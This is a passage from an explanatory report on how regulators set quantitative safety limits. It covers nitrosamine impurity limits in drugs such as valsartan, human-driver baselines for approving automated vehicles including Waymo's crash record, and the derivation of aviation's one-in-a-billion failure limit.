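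The contamination went unnoticed for six years. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Sartan medicines* explains that routine tests did not detect NDMA and NDEA because they were not among the known impurities of this group of drugs. The average amount, 60 parts per million or 0.006% of the ingredient, was also below the 0.05% above which manufacturers generally have to report an unexpected impurity. ICH's guideline could not have prompted a search when the process changed, because ICH adopted it in 2014 and did not apply it retrospectively.

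The general limit did not apply to NDMA, both because nitrosamines are in the cohort of concern and because NDMA had its own cancer data. The contamination would have failed the general limit anyway. EMA put the highest daily dose at 24.1 µg, which is 16 times the general limit and about 250 times NDMA's own. EMA's estimate of the harm follows from the same straight line:

**extra cancers per 100,000 people = (daily dose ÷ daily limit) × (years taken ÷ 70)**

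For 24.1 µg a day over six years, this gives 251 × 6/70, or about 22 extra cancers per 100,000 patients. For NDEA, at 3.7 µg a day over four years, it gives 8 per 100,000. A patient exposed to both would have had an extra risk of about 1 in 3,400. The formula also reproduces the first estimate, in EMA's *Update on review of recalled valsartan medicines*, of 1 in 5,000 for seven years at the average level of contamination. After further tests, EMA's *Update on review of valsartan medicines* kept the estimate at about 1 in 5,000.

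### Limits based on chemical structure

Manufacturers then found nitrosamines in many other drugs. Some were small molecules like NDMA, and others were complex nitrosamines, which form when the drug molecule itself gains a nitroso group (a nitrogen and an oxygen atom). Each complex nitrosamine is usually unique to one drug and has no cancer data. Regulators based its limit on a similar chemical that had been tested, if there was one, and otherwise used a very strict default. FDA's *Determining Recommended Acceptable Intake Limits for N-nitrosamine Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* acknowledges that this default significantly affected drug supply.

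In 2023 an international group of regulators replaced the default with the *carcinogenic potency categorization approach*, a scheme that sets a limit from a chemical's structure alone. Potent nitrosamines usually become dangerous when an enzyme attacks a carbon atom next to the nitroso group, producing a fragment that damages DNA. The enzyme needs a hydrogen atom on that carbon, so the scheme starts with a score for the number of hydrogens on the carbons on each side of the nitroso group. It then adds points for features that hinder the reaction and subtracts points for features that help it, so a higher total indicates a less potent chemical.

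| Category | Score | Limit (ng a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or less | 26.5 in the US, 18 in some other regions |
| 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 400 |
| 4 | 4 or more | 1,500 |
| 5 | No score needed, because the structure blocks the reaction | 1,500 |

NDEA has two hydrogens on each side, so it scores 1 and falls in category 1. Nitroso-bisoprolol, an impurity of the heart drug bisoprolol, has one hydrogen on one side and two on the other, which scores 3. A nearby hydroxyl group (oxygen and hydrogen) adds a point, so the total is 4 and the limit is 1,500 ng. This equals the general limit of 1.5 µg, so the least potent nitrosamines get the same limit as other mutagens.

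The scheme rests on little evidence. Kruhlak (2024), in *Carcinogenic Potency Categorization Approach (CPCA)*, lists 23 structural features but only 81 chemicals to learn them from. Experts set the weights by hand using all the available data, so they had no separate chemicals on which to check the predictions. FDA reports that the scheme correctly identifies the highest-risk nitrosamines, but this mainly shows that it fits the data used to build it. The complex nitrosamines that most need a limit are also the least similar to the small molecules in the training set.

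A manufacturer can ask for a limit higher than the category limit. According to Dorsam in *Nitrosamines in Drugs*, the FDA can raise the limit to 1,500 ng based on suitable laboratory tests, but requires a mutation test in live animals to go higher. European regulators publish their own list of limits and added substances to it in December 2025, according to *CMDh/EMA*.

### Whether the limits are too strict

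Running a two-year cancer study on every impurity would be impractical, so researchers use a four-week test that counts mutations in rats or mice. At FDA's *FY 2026 GDUFA Public Workshop* in June 2026, Robert Jolly of the drug maker Eli Lilly presented results for seven nitrosamines with good cancer data. Their potency in the mutation test explained 95% of the variation in their TD50 values (on a logarithmic scale).

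Companies also submitted results for 33 complex nitrosamines. Only nine caused mutations in the animals, and none was particularly potent. A quicker test in bacteria agreed with the animal test in 79% of cases, as reported in *Ames concordance with the in vivo transgenic rodent TGR gene mutation assay* from the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), which brings together companies, academics and regulators.

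To turn a mutation result into a limit, researchers compare the new chemical with a well-studied one:

**new limit = known chemical's limit × (new chemical's mutation dose ÷ known chemical's mutation dose)**

The mutation dose is a cautious estimate of the dose that raises mutations by 50%. Stephanie Simon of the drug maker Merck KGaA used NDEA as the known chemical and calculated a limit of 64 µg a day for nitroso-bisoprolol, 43 times the category limit. Roper and colleagues cite similar findings for impurities in the diabetes drug sitagliptin, the antidepressants fluoxetine and duloxetine, and atomoxetine, which treats attention deficit disorder.

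These results suggest that the limits for many complex nitrosamines are too strict, perhaps by a wide margin. But the close match with cancer data comes from seven chemicals, mostly small ones, and nobody has cancer studies of the complex ones to confirm it. Companies chose which of the 33 to test and submit. Teva, another drug maker, paid for the work by Roper and colleagues, and all these companies would benefit from looser limits. Nitroso-bisoprolol had passed the standard laboratory tests before a more sensitive bacterial test and the animal study showed that it was a mutagen.

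Jolly acknowledged that regulators have not yet accepted potency estimates from mutation tests. Dorsam says regulators are considering new limits for the categories and new structural features, including molecular weight. Houri Simonian of the generic drug maker Apotex told the FDA workshop that when limits change during a product's life, they tend to go down. She also said the company had to develop two tests for the same tablet because the US set a limit of 1,500 ng for an impurity that European regulators treat as non-mutagenic.

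### The dispute over the straight line

Straight-line extrapolation covers risks too small for animal experiments to measure. Researchers would need 300,000 animals to expect three tumours at a risk of 1 in 100,000, even if the strain never developed tumours on its own. A typical study has about 50 animals at each dose.

Critics object that the body breaks down small amounts of a chemical before they reach the DNA and repairs much of the damage from any that do, so doses below some threshold have no effect. Johnson, in *Using In Vivo Mutation Data for Risk Assessment of Nitrosamine Impurities*, argues that every DNA-damaging chemical studied so far has such a threshold. Johnson has worked as a paid consultant for Teva, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If there is a threshold, a regulator could start from a dose with little or no effect and divide it by uncertainty factors. ICH already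 permits this method for individual chemicals with good evidence of a threshold.

Defenders of the straight-line model reply that an effect too small to detect in a study of 50 animals can still matter when 50 million people are exposed. People also differ in how well they repair DNA, and they already take in some nitrosamines from food and water. A drug impurity adds to that intake, so some patients may already be past a threshold measured in laboratory animals without this background exposure.

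The best direct evidence comes from a study of these same chemicals, published in 1991, in which Richard Peto and colleagues gave NDMA or NDEA to 4,080 rats at many different doses. At the lower doses, liver tumours rose roughly in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a threshold. This is a strong result for nitrosamines, but even the lowest doses carried a risk hundreds of times higher than 1 in 100,000.

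A short course at a higher dose may be as safe as a small dose for life. HESI's *Evaluating the lifetime cumulative dose as a basis for carcinogenic potency* supports this for eight nitrosamines and an aflatoxin, for which total lifetime dose tracked potency. But the FDA still does not apply the higher short-term limits to nitrosamines. Dorsam notes that some have caused tumours in rodents after one or a few doses, that a high daily dose might overwhelm DNA repair, and that patients on several drugs may take in several nitrosamines at once.

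ICH calls the 1 in 100,000 figure "a highly hypothetical concept" and expects the real risk to be much lower. Overestimating the risk is reasonable when setting a limit, which can be cautious. But EMA used the same linear extrapolation to estimate how many valsartan patients might get cancer, and a cautious assumption makes that estimate less accurate.

### What the record can show

ICH has kept the general limit at 1.5 µg since 2014, while regulators have replaced the strict default for nitrosamines with limits up to about 80 times looser. But almost no result could have contradicted the general limit, because the lifetime cancer risk it allows, 1 in 100,000, is too small to observe. Among 100,000 people, about 33,000 or more will develop cancer, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 150. By contrast, a large trial can check the heart-risk margins the FDA set for diabetes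 drugs.

Even the 22 extra cancers estimated for valsartan would be too few to detect against that variation. French health records on 1.4 million valsartan users show no overall increase in cancer among those who took contaminated tablets, but they do show 12% more liver cancer and 10% more melanoma. The liver increase is 3.7 extra cases a year per 100,000 people, which would exceed EMA's lifetime prediction for NDMA within six years. If NDMA caused all of those cases, the straight line underestimated the risk. However, other differences between the patients, such as how much they drank, could explain an increase as small as 12%.

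Toxicologists had known for decades that NDMA caused cancer in animals, and ICH had already singled out its chemical family. But the manufacturer and regulators failed to include NDMA in the list of impurities to test for. A laboratory finds a trace of NDMA only if it runs a test sensitive enough to detect it.

The cancer calculation also leaves out the harm from losing access to a medicine. According to the FDA, finding nitrosamines in drugs has led some manufacturers to discontinue products and has sometimes caused shortages. For a patient with severe high blood pressure, a few months without treatment could easily be more dangerous than a 1 in 5,000 lifetime risk of cancer.

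## Using human drivers as the baseline for automated vehicles

Governments have counted deaths from human driving for decades, and few new technologies have such a large accident record for comparison. But the record combines drunk drivers with sober ones, motorways with city streets, and old cars with new ones, so regulators still have to decide which drivers an automated vehicle should match.

### The example in the EU regulation

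The EU was the first market to adopt rules for approving fully driverless vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a manufacturer must show that its vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. A driverless vehicle may therefore be as risky as a manually driven one but no riskier, which is a margin of 1, as in the French railway rule.

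The manufacturer chooses its own threshold, but where the data exist, it must take account of accident records, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles and the state of the art in technology. A footnote gives the example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (one death per 10 million hours), based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it also rules out unreasonable risk.

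The Commission's Joint Research Centre published guidance on the footnote two years later. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain that the figure comes from aggregate accident data and counts the deaths of all road users involved, per hour of vehicle operation. Such data describe the whole transport system, so they don't reflect a particular type of vehicle, road or city. They also can't separate careful drivers from the rest, or show how many crashes the latest safety technology would have prevented. The guidance suggests that manufacturers compensate with a stricter threshold.

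It also recommends comparing each automated service with its human equivalent, such as robotaxis with taxis and shuttles with buses. This choice can change the limit more than any of the corrections. EASA compiled EU death rates for its work on air taxis, and they show 95.4 deaths per billion passenger hours for car occupants and 6.4 for bus passengers. The maker of a driverless shuttle could therefore set a limit on passenger deaths about fifteen times as high by comparing the shuttle with cars instead of buses.

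The footnote contains no arithmetic, but a rough reconstruction is possible. About 20,600 people died on EU roads in 2022. If vehicles covered about 3.5 trillion kilometres at an average of 45 km/h, they operated for about 78 billion hours:

**20,600 deaths ÷ 78 billion hours ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour**

This is 2.6 times the Commission's figure. The distance and speed are assumptions, but the average speed would have to be only 17 km/h to bring the rate down to 10⁻⁷. The Commission may have rounded to the nearest power of ten, or it may have started from a risk per person, since 95.4 deaths per billion passenger hours is almost exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour. The per-person rate leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who make up nearly half of EU road deaths, and it divides by the combined hours of everyone in the car instead of the hours the car is driven.

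A vehicle that met the example threshold would be more than twice as safe as the average vehicle on EU roads, although the regulation requires only that it be no more dangerous than average.

The figure is unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to allow unlimited production of cars that park themselves. It revised some definitions and test provisions but kept the footnote and the definition of unreasonable risk. For automated parking, it added a speed limit of 30 km/h and a requirement that the car avoid every collision with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. A ban on collisions is practical for parking because a car at walking pace can nearly always stop, but it would not be practical on a motorway.

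### Which human driver

The regulation refers to three comparators: existing traffic, competent and careful drivers, and the best technology. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on a similar choice, asking whether an automated vehicle should be safer than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful one, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some respondents thought all three standards were too low.

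The table applies several comparators to a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, the annual registration limit for one vehicle type under the EU's small-series scheme. Each vehicle runs twelve hours a day, so the fleet runs about 6.6 million hours a year.

| Comparator | Deaths per 10 million hours | The fleet may cause one death every… |
|---|---|---|
| Average EU driver | 2.6 | 7 months |
| Average driver in a new car | 2.1 | 9 months |
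| Competent and careful driver | 1.7 | 11 months |
| The Commission's example | 1.0 | 18 months |
| Best automated service so far | 0.2 | 7 years |

The row for careful drivers assumes that drunk, speeding and distracted drivers account for 40% of deaths and 5% of driving hours. Excluding these drivers leaves 60% of the deaths in 95% of the hours, which lowers the rate by a little over a third. This probably overstates the difference, because some of the excluded deaths happen when a reckless driver hits a careful one, a risk that automated cars will also face.

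The figures for new cars and automated services come from insurance claims against Waymo, the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles with modern driver assistance. Waymo's claims were therefore 8% of the first group's and 10% of the second's, which implies that drivers of the latest vehicles had about a fifth fewer claims than drivers in general. These ratios may well not hold for deaths in Europe, but they show that the threshold depends heavily on what counts as the best technology. If they did hold, using new cars with human drivers as the baseline would tighten the threshold by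 a fifth, and using an existing robotaxi service would make it about twelve times stricter.

Under the last comparator, each safer service would also raise the requirement for the next company, as each safer railway can under the French rule. That would protect the public, but it could leave the first successful company without competitors, because a newcomer would have to match its record before carrying any passengers.

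A regulator can also define a careful driver by behaviour, without using accident rates. The UN rules for automated lane keeping include mathematical models of a driver, and engineers use them to decide which collisions a competent person could have prevented. The EU regulation has a similar rule for road users who cut in front of an automated vehicle. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is greater than:

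**closing speed ÷ (2 × braking rate) + reaction time + ½ × time to reach full braking**

For ordinary vehicles, the Commission assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, such a vehicle needs 1.4 seconds to avoid a collision. A person who takes a second to react would need 2.3 seconds, so the vehicle has to avoid some crashes that an alert human could not. In this situation the Commission bases the standard on what machines can do, although its general definition of unreasonable risk refers to manual driving.

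### Why matching the average may be too little

An automated car that only matched the average death rate for human drivers would make many of its passengers less safe. A minority of dangerous drivers raise that average, so most drivers are safer than it suggests. On the assumptions in the table, a careful driver who switched to a car with the average risk would increase their risk per hour on the road by more than half. They would also give up their partial control over that risk to a company's software, and Starr's work suggests that people demand more safety when they have less control.

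Survey results are similar. Peng Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that Chinese respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. On the reconstructed EU rate, that would be about 0.6 deaths per 10 million hours, stricter than the Commission's example. Azim Shariff and colleagues reported in 2021 that people demanded even more safety in some cases, partly because they generally distrust algorithms and partly because drivers believe they are better than average. Many of those drivers are right, for the reason given above, but far more believe it than can be right. As in earlier surveys of acceptable risk, respondents gave up nothing by asking for more safety.

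The European Transport Safety Council, or ETSC, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for safer transport, made a more specific case in its comments on the draft EU regulation. It objected to letting manufacturers define the acceptable level of safety for their own vehicles, even with an authority's approval, and wanted regulators to set it. It also asked for:

- a level of safety above what recent accident data show for the same service or area, because the EU aims to halve road deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030
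- a count of serious injuries as well as deaths
- periodic reviews that make the standard stricter
- independent access to the vehicles' raw data, since the diesel emissions scandal had shown the danger of relying on manufacturers' figures

The Commission accepted ETSC's suggested replacement for the word "jaywalking" but still left the acceptance criteria to manufacturers. The later guidance is closer to ETSC's position, as it calls raising the criteria over time good practice. Manufacturers can ignore that advice, so it is weaker than a scheduled review.

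Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes the related complaint that human driving is a poor standard. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, with no improvement. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 3.3 to 4.2 deaths per 10 million hours, well above the EU rate. A company whose vehicles matched American drivers would exceed the Commission's example by a factor of three or four.

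### The cost of waiting

The opposing argument is that people keep dying in ordinary cars while regulators wait for better automated ones. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared models of allowing automated vehicles once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with models of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives under nearly all the conditions they tried, and in the long run the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of American lives.

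Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a region, and automated cars that could replace them are 20% safer now and will be 80% safer in five years. Launching now would save 20 lives a year, or 100 before the better cars arrive. But if a scandal over the early cars then led to a five-year ban, the region would lose the 80 lives a year that the better cars would have saved, or 400 in total. An early launch therefore saves lives on average only if the chance of such a ban is below 25%.

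A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 provides some evidence about that chance. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business a year later. Waymo kept operating in the same city. The backlash destroyed one company without stopping the technology, which makes the early start look better than the example suggests.

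The argument also assumes that the early cars are safer than people. If the cars must be 10% safer, a regulator who modestly overestimates their safety would approve cars that kill more people than they save. A stricter threshold leaves room for that error. It seems reasonable to demand a large improvement while the evidence is thin, provided the regulator relaxes that demand as the cars accumulate miles.

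### The UN rules of 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The rules are in two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a technical regulation that each country decides whether to write into its own law.

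The first of the new UN texts on driverless vehicles, a regulation, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too optimistic for this text.

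The central requirement is that an automated vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This excludes the drunk and speeding drivers who are part of the average. But the UN forum did not turn it into a death rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. The draft does contain general rules, for example that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision". At a UN session in March, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group described both texts as relying less on strict tests with pass marks than on three other things:

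- a safety management system, which auditors check
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use
- a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the conditions it will drive in

Sidley points out that the rules have to work both in the EU, where authorities approve a vehicle before sale, and in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. Without a single required number, each country has some freedom to fit the rules to its own legal system. The EU guidance also gives a practical reason for not requiring a single number, because accident data detailed enough to calculate an acceptable risk for one service in one area may not exist.

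These are good reasons not to impose a single worldwide number, but they don't justify letting a manufacturer decide what a competent driver is. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer would explain how it determined that level of competence, and could use crash data from a selected group of drivers, a model of how a good driver behaves, or both. The proposal presumes that none of these options is better than the others. One company could then remove drunk drivers from police data, another could use a reaction-time model, and both could claim to match a careful human without meeting the same standard.

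Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found a similar problem in earlier European rules. People can agree that vehicles should be "safe" while meaning different things by it, and the reviewed rules specify which risks are unreasonable without defining risk. The researchers recommend explicit definitions and warn against writing rules as if safety meant no risk, since a car that took no risks would hardly move. Taken literally, a ban on causing collisions comes close to requiring zero risk.

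A safety case and a numeric threshold can be used together. A regulator could set a death or injury rate and let each manufacturer argue in its own way that its vehicle meets it, as the example in the EU footnote allows. The UN forum left setting such a rate to individual countries.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven far more miles without a human driver than any other company whose results researchers have studied in detail. It has published comparisons of its cars' crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. These comparisons include every crash that involves a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

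The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Waymo did not have a significantly higher rate of any crash type than human drivers.

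| Comparison | Miles (million) | Outcome | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo staff, 2023 | 7.1 | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| | | Any reported injury | 80% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 | Bodily injury claims | 92% |
| Independent institute, 2026 | about 50 | Police-reportable crashes | 68% |
| | | Crashes with injuries | 81% |
| Waymo's website, through June 2026 | over 270 | Crashes with injuries | 82% |
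| | | Serious injury or worse | 95% |

The four studies cover overlapping mileage, so they are not independent tests. But they use different data and come from different groups, and all find that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) adds some support from the mix of crash types across all American companies that file federal reports, although its method can't measure how often crashes happen.

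The results depend on how researchers construct the human benchmark. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, and the later Waymo studies make three main corrections:

1. **Location.** Crash rates differ greatly between cities. On Waymo's website, the human rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix, 0.15 in Los Angeles and 0.39 in San Francisco. A national average would therefore be a poor comparison. Later studies also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.
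2. **Road type.** Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Waymo's cars have mostly driven on city streets, so Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets only.
3. **Unreported crashes.** Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't call the police. US officials estimate that police never hear of about a third of injury crashes, so researchers raise the human rate to allow for them.

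All three corrections are justified, but they tend to raise the human crash rate, which makes Waymo look better. Their effect is too small to explain Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, which would still be nearly three-quarters without the allowance for unreported crashes.

Waymo employees carried out most of this research, so an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, is especially useful. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places. Streetsblog USA reports crash reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. The lower San Francisco figure may reflect differences in which crashes police record. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that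 Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than the human rate, which a combined result for the four cities may not show.

The choice of comparison group is also open to question. The EU guidance recommends comparing robotaxis with taxis, but Waymo's benchmarks include everyone who drives in the area, in vehicles of all ages. When the insurance study accounted for vehicle age, the reduction in injury claims fell only from 92% to 90%. Professional drivers may be a harder benchmark to beat. At least one study has compared robotaxis in San Francisco with Uber drivers, which is closer to what the EU guidance recommends.

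### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's record provides the least evidence about deaths, the harm in the EU's example. At the American average of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three or four deaths in 270 million miles. At least two fatal crashes had involved a Waymo car by the end of 2025, though other road users appear to have caused both. If there were no others through June 2026, the count is slightly below the human average, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a count that low about a third of the time. Showing directly that Waymo's death rate is lower would take several times as many miles.

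The EU's example gives a similarly unclear answer. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles per hour, they drove for about 18 million hours, and the example would allow 1.8 deaths, so the fleet would pass with one death and narrowly fail with two. The result could depend on whether the regulator counts a death that occurs when a speeding driver hits a line of stopped cars that includes a robotaxi. The EU guidance counts all road users involved in an accident, so it would probably include such a death.

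Serious injuries are better evidence than deaths because there are more of them. Waymo (2026) reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. The published rates imply about three such crashes, compared with 57 for human drivers. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. A fleet with so few serious injuries is unlikely to have as many deaths as human drivers would.

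The relation between injuries and deaths may differ between automated cars and human drivers. Many road deaths happen at high speed, at night or on rural roads, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's data come from urban roads that the company had already mapped. The data support a claim about those roads, so a company that wanted to run the same cars on icy rural roads would need a new benchmark and new evidence.

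### Whether the baseline has held up

The Commission's example has remained in place for four years, and the EU didn't tighten or replace it in 2026, but this means little because no manufacturer has to meet it. The UN forum adopted a standard without any number. The idea of matching a human driver has lasted much better than any particular rate.

Waymo's injury rates are well within any threshold based on human drivers, including one that requires its cars to be four or five times as safe. Waymo achieved these rates in American cities under rules that set no such threshold, so they show that the standard is achievable but not that having one made the cars safer. They also suggest that a regulator who requires only the safety of an average human driver is asking for much less than the technology can deliver.

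Human accident records cover most of the ways automated cars hurt people, since a collision with a cyclist causes the same injuries whoever is driving. They are less useful for failures that are rare among human drivers. Few people would pull over with a pedestrian trapped under the car, as the Cruise vehicle did. Human drivers also make their mistakes mostly independently, whereas the cars in a fleet run similar software, so many can fail at once. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights in much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city and blocked traffic. A crash rate per mile would not have included a death caused by those cars delaying an ambulance.

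## Adding a safety margin and dividing the total among components

The accident record of human drivers can supply a limit for a whole vehicle, but an engineer designing one part needs a limit for that part. The best-known limit of this kind comes from aviation, where a failure that could destroy an airliner may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). EASA chose the same figure for electric air taxis.

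### From one in a million to one in a billion

The figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts the derivation in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft manufacturers:

1. British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight hour.
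2. They roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, such as its hydraulics and electrics. All systems together could therefore cause one severe accident in 10 million hours.
3. Checking that every hazard added up to less than this total proved onerous and somewhat impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic *failure conditions*. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever combination of broken parts leads to it.
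4. They gave each condition an equal share.

**10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour**

Only the overall accident rate could have come fairly directly from accident records, and it is only an order-of-magnitude figure. The 10% share attributed to system failures is a rough estimate, the count of 100 possible failure conditions is an assumption that made certification manageable, and dividing the risk equally among them was a choice. British regulators wrote the resulting threshold into their general airworthiness rules, and the FAA adopted it in 1982.

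The derivation contains no safety margin. If an aircraft had exactly 100 catastrophic conditions, each at its limit, its systems would cause as many accidents per hour as the systems of older aircraft did. The limit is one in a billion rather than one in a million only because the same risk has been divided up. To make the new aircraft's systems ten times safer, a regulator would have had to set the limit at one in 10 billion.

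### If the number of conditions is wrong

The third step has the weakest support, and the total depends directly on it.

| Catastrophic conditions | Accidents from systems, if each condition is at 1 in a billion | Limit per condition that keeps the total at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 33 million hours | 1 in 300 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million hours | 1 in 10 billion |

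With 30 conditions, the 70 unused shares leave a hidden safety margin of a factor of about three, which could cover conditions nobody had thought of. With 1,000, the systems alone would cause accidents at the full rate that the regulators started from. If accidents from other causes stayed the same, the aircraft would be almost twice as dangerous as its predecessors, even though it met every limit.

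The FAA also allows some leeway in the limit itself, because data on component failures are seldom precise. It accepts a calculated probability of up to three in a billion, and sometimes higher, as "on the order of" one in a billion. A hundred conditions, each with a probability of three in a billion per hour, would cause three accidents in 10 million hours.

The count also depends on how an analyst describes the aircraft. "Loss of pitch control" gets one share if the analyst treats it as a single condition, but three if the analyst splits it into three conditions by cause. In a collection of worked examples, the European Railway Agency (2022) warns that a serious hazard can look negligible once someone has divided it into enough small ones. Its remedy is to cap the combined risk of all the hazards that analysts set aside as minor, for example at 10% of the total. The aviation rule has no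 such cap because it set a limit per condition so that analysts wouldn't have to add up the risks.

The FAA does not expect a condition that meets the limit to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. Any one condition at the limit then has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, so it seems fair not to expect it. But a hundred such conditions would together cause about six crashes.

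Equal shares are also inefficient. A design fails if one condition is at 5 in a billion and the other 99 are far below the limit, although it may be much safer overall than a design with all 100 exactly at the limit. An unequal division could put the effort where risk is easiest to reduce. But equal shares let the maker of the landing gear work to a fixed number without knowing what the maker of the autopilot has achieved.

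### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers usually meet a target of one failure in a billion hours by installing backups rather than by building a single component that reliable. They calculate the probability that every backup fails along with the main component by multiplying the individual probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

Suppose an aircraft has two flight-control computers, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred comes from something that disables both computers, such as a fault in a shared power supply:

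**rate of losing both ≈ (rate for one)² + shared fraction × rate for one**

The first term is still 1 in 10 billion, but the second is 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. A third computer on the same power supply would not help. Meeting the limit would require fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures to have a shared cause, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish that from failure data.

One condition with this flaw would double the total for an aircraft whose other 99 conditions were exactly at the limit. Ten would raise it elevenfold, to more than one accident per million hours. Shared causes can also make the total too high. If one electrical fire triggers five catastrophic conditions at once, adding their probabilities counts the same accident five times. That overstates the risk by at most a factor of five, whereas a shared cause among backups can make an estimate a thousand times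 too low.

In 1989 a disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart. The plane had three hydraulic systems, but the backups didn't help because fragments of the disc cut the lines of all three. The crew steered with the remaining engines, but 112 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its list of possible shared causes includes leaking fluids, local fires, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

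### Why the number needs fail-safe design

Under the *fail-safe* principle, a designer must assume that any single component will fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. A part that breaks once in 100 billion hours is still unacceptable if the aircraft cannot survive without it. The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it forbids manufacturers from using probabilities to argue for one.

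This principle came before the number. The Concorde standard set numerical limits for the less serious kinds of failure but none for an individual catastrophic condition, because no single failure was supposed to cause one. When British regulators later introduced the limit of one in a billion, they applied it only to combinations of failures. The FAA now uses these levels:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
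|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

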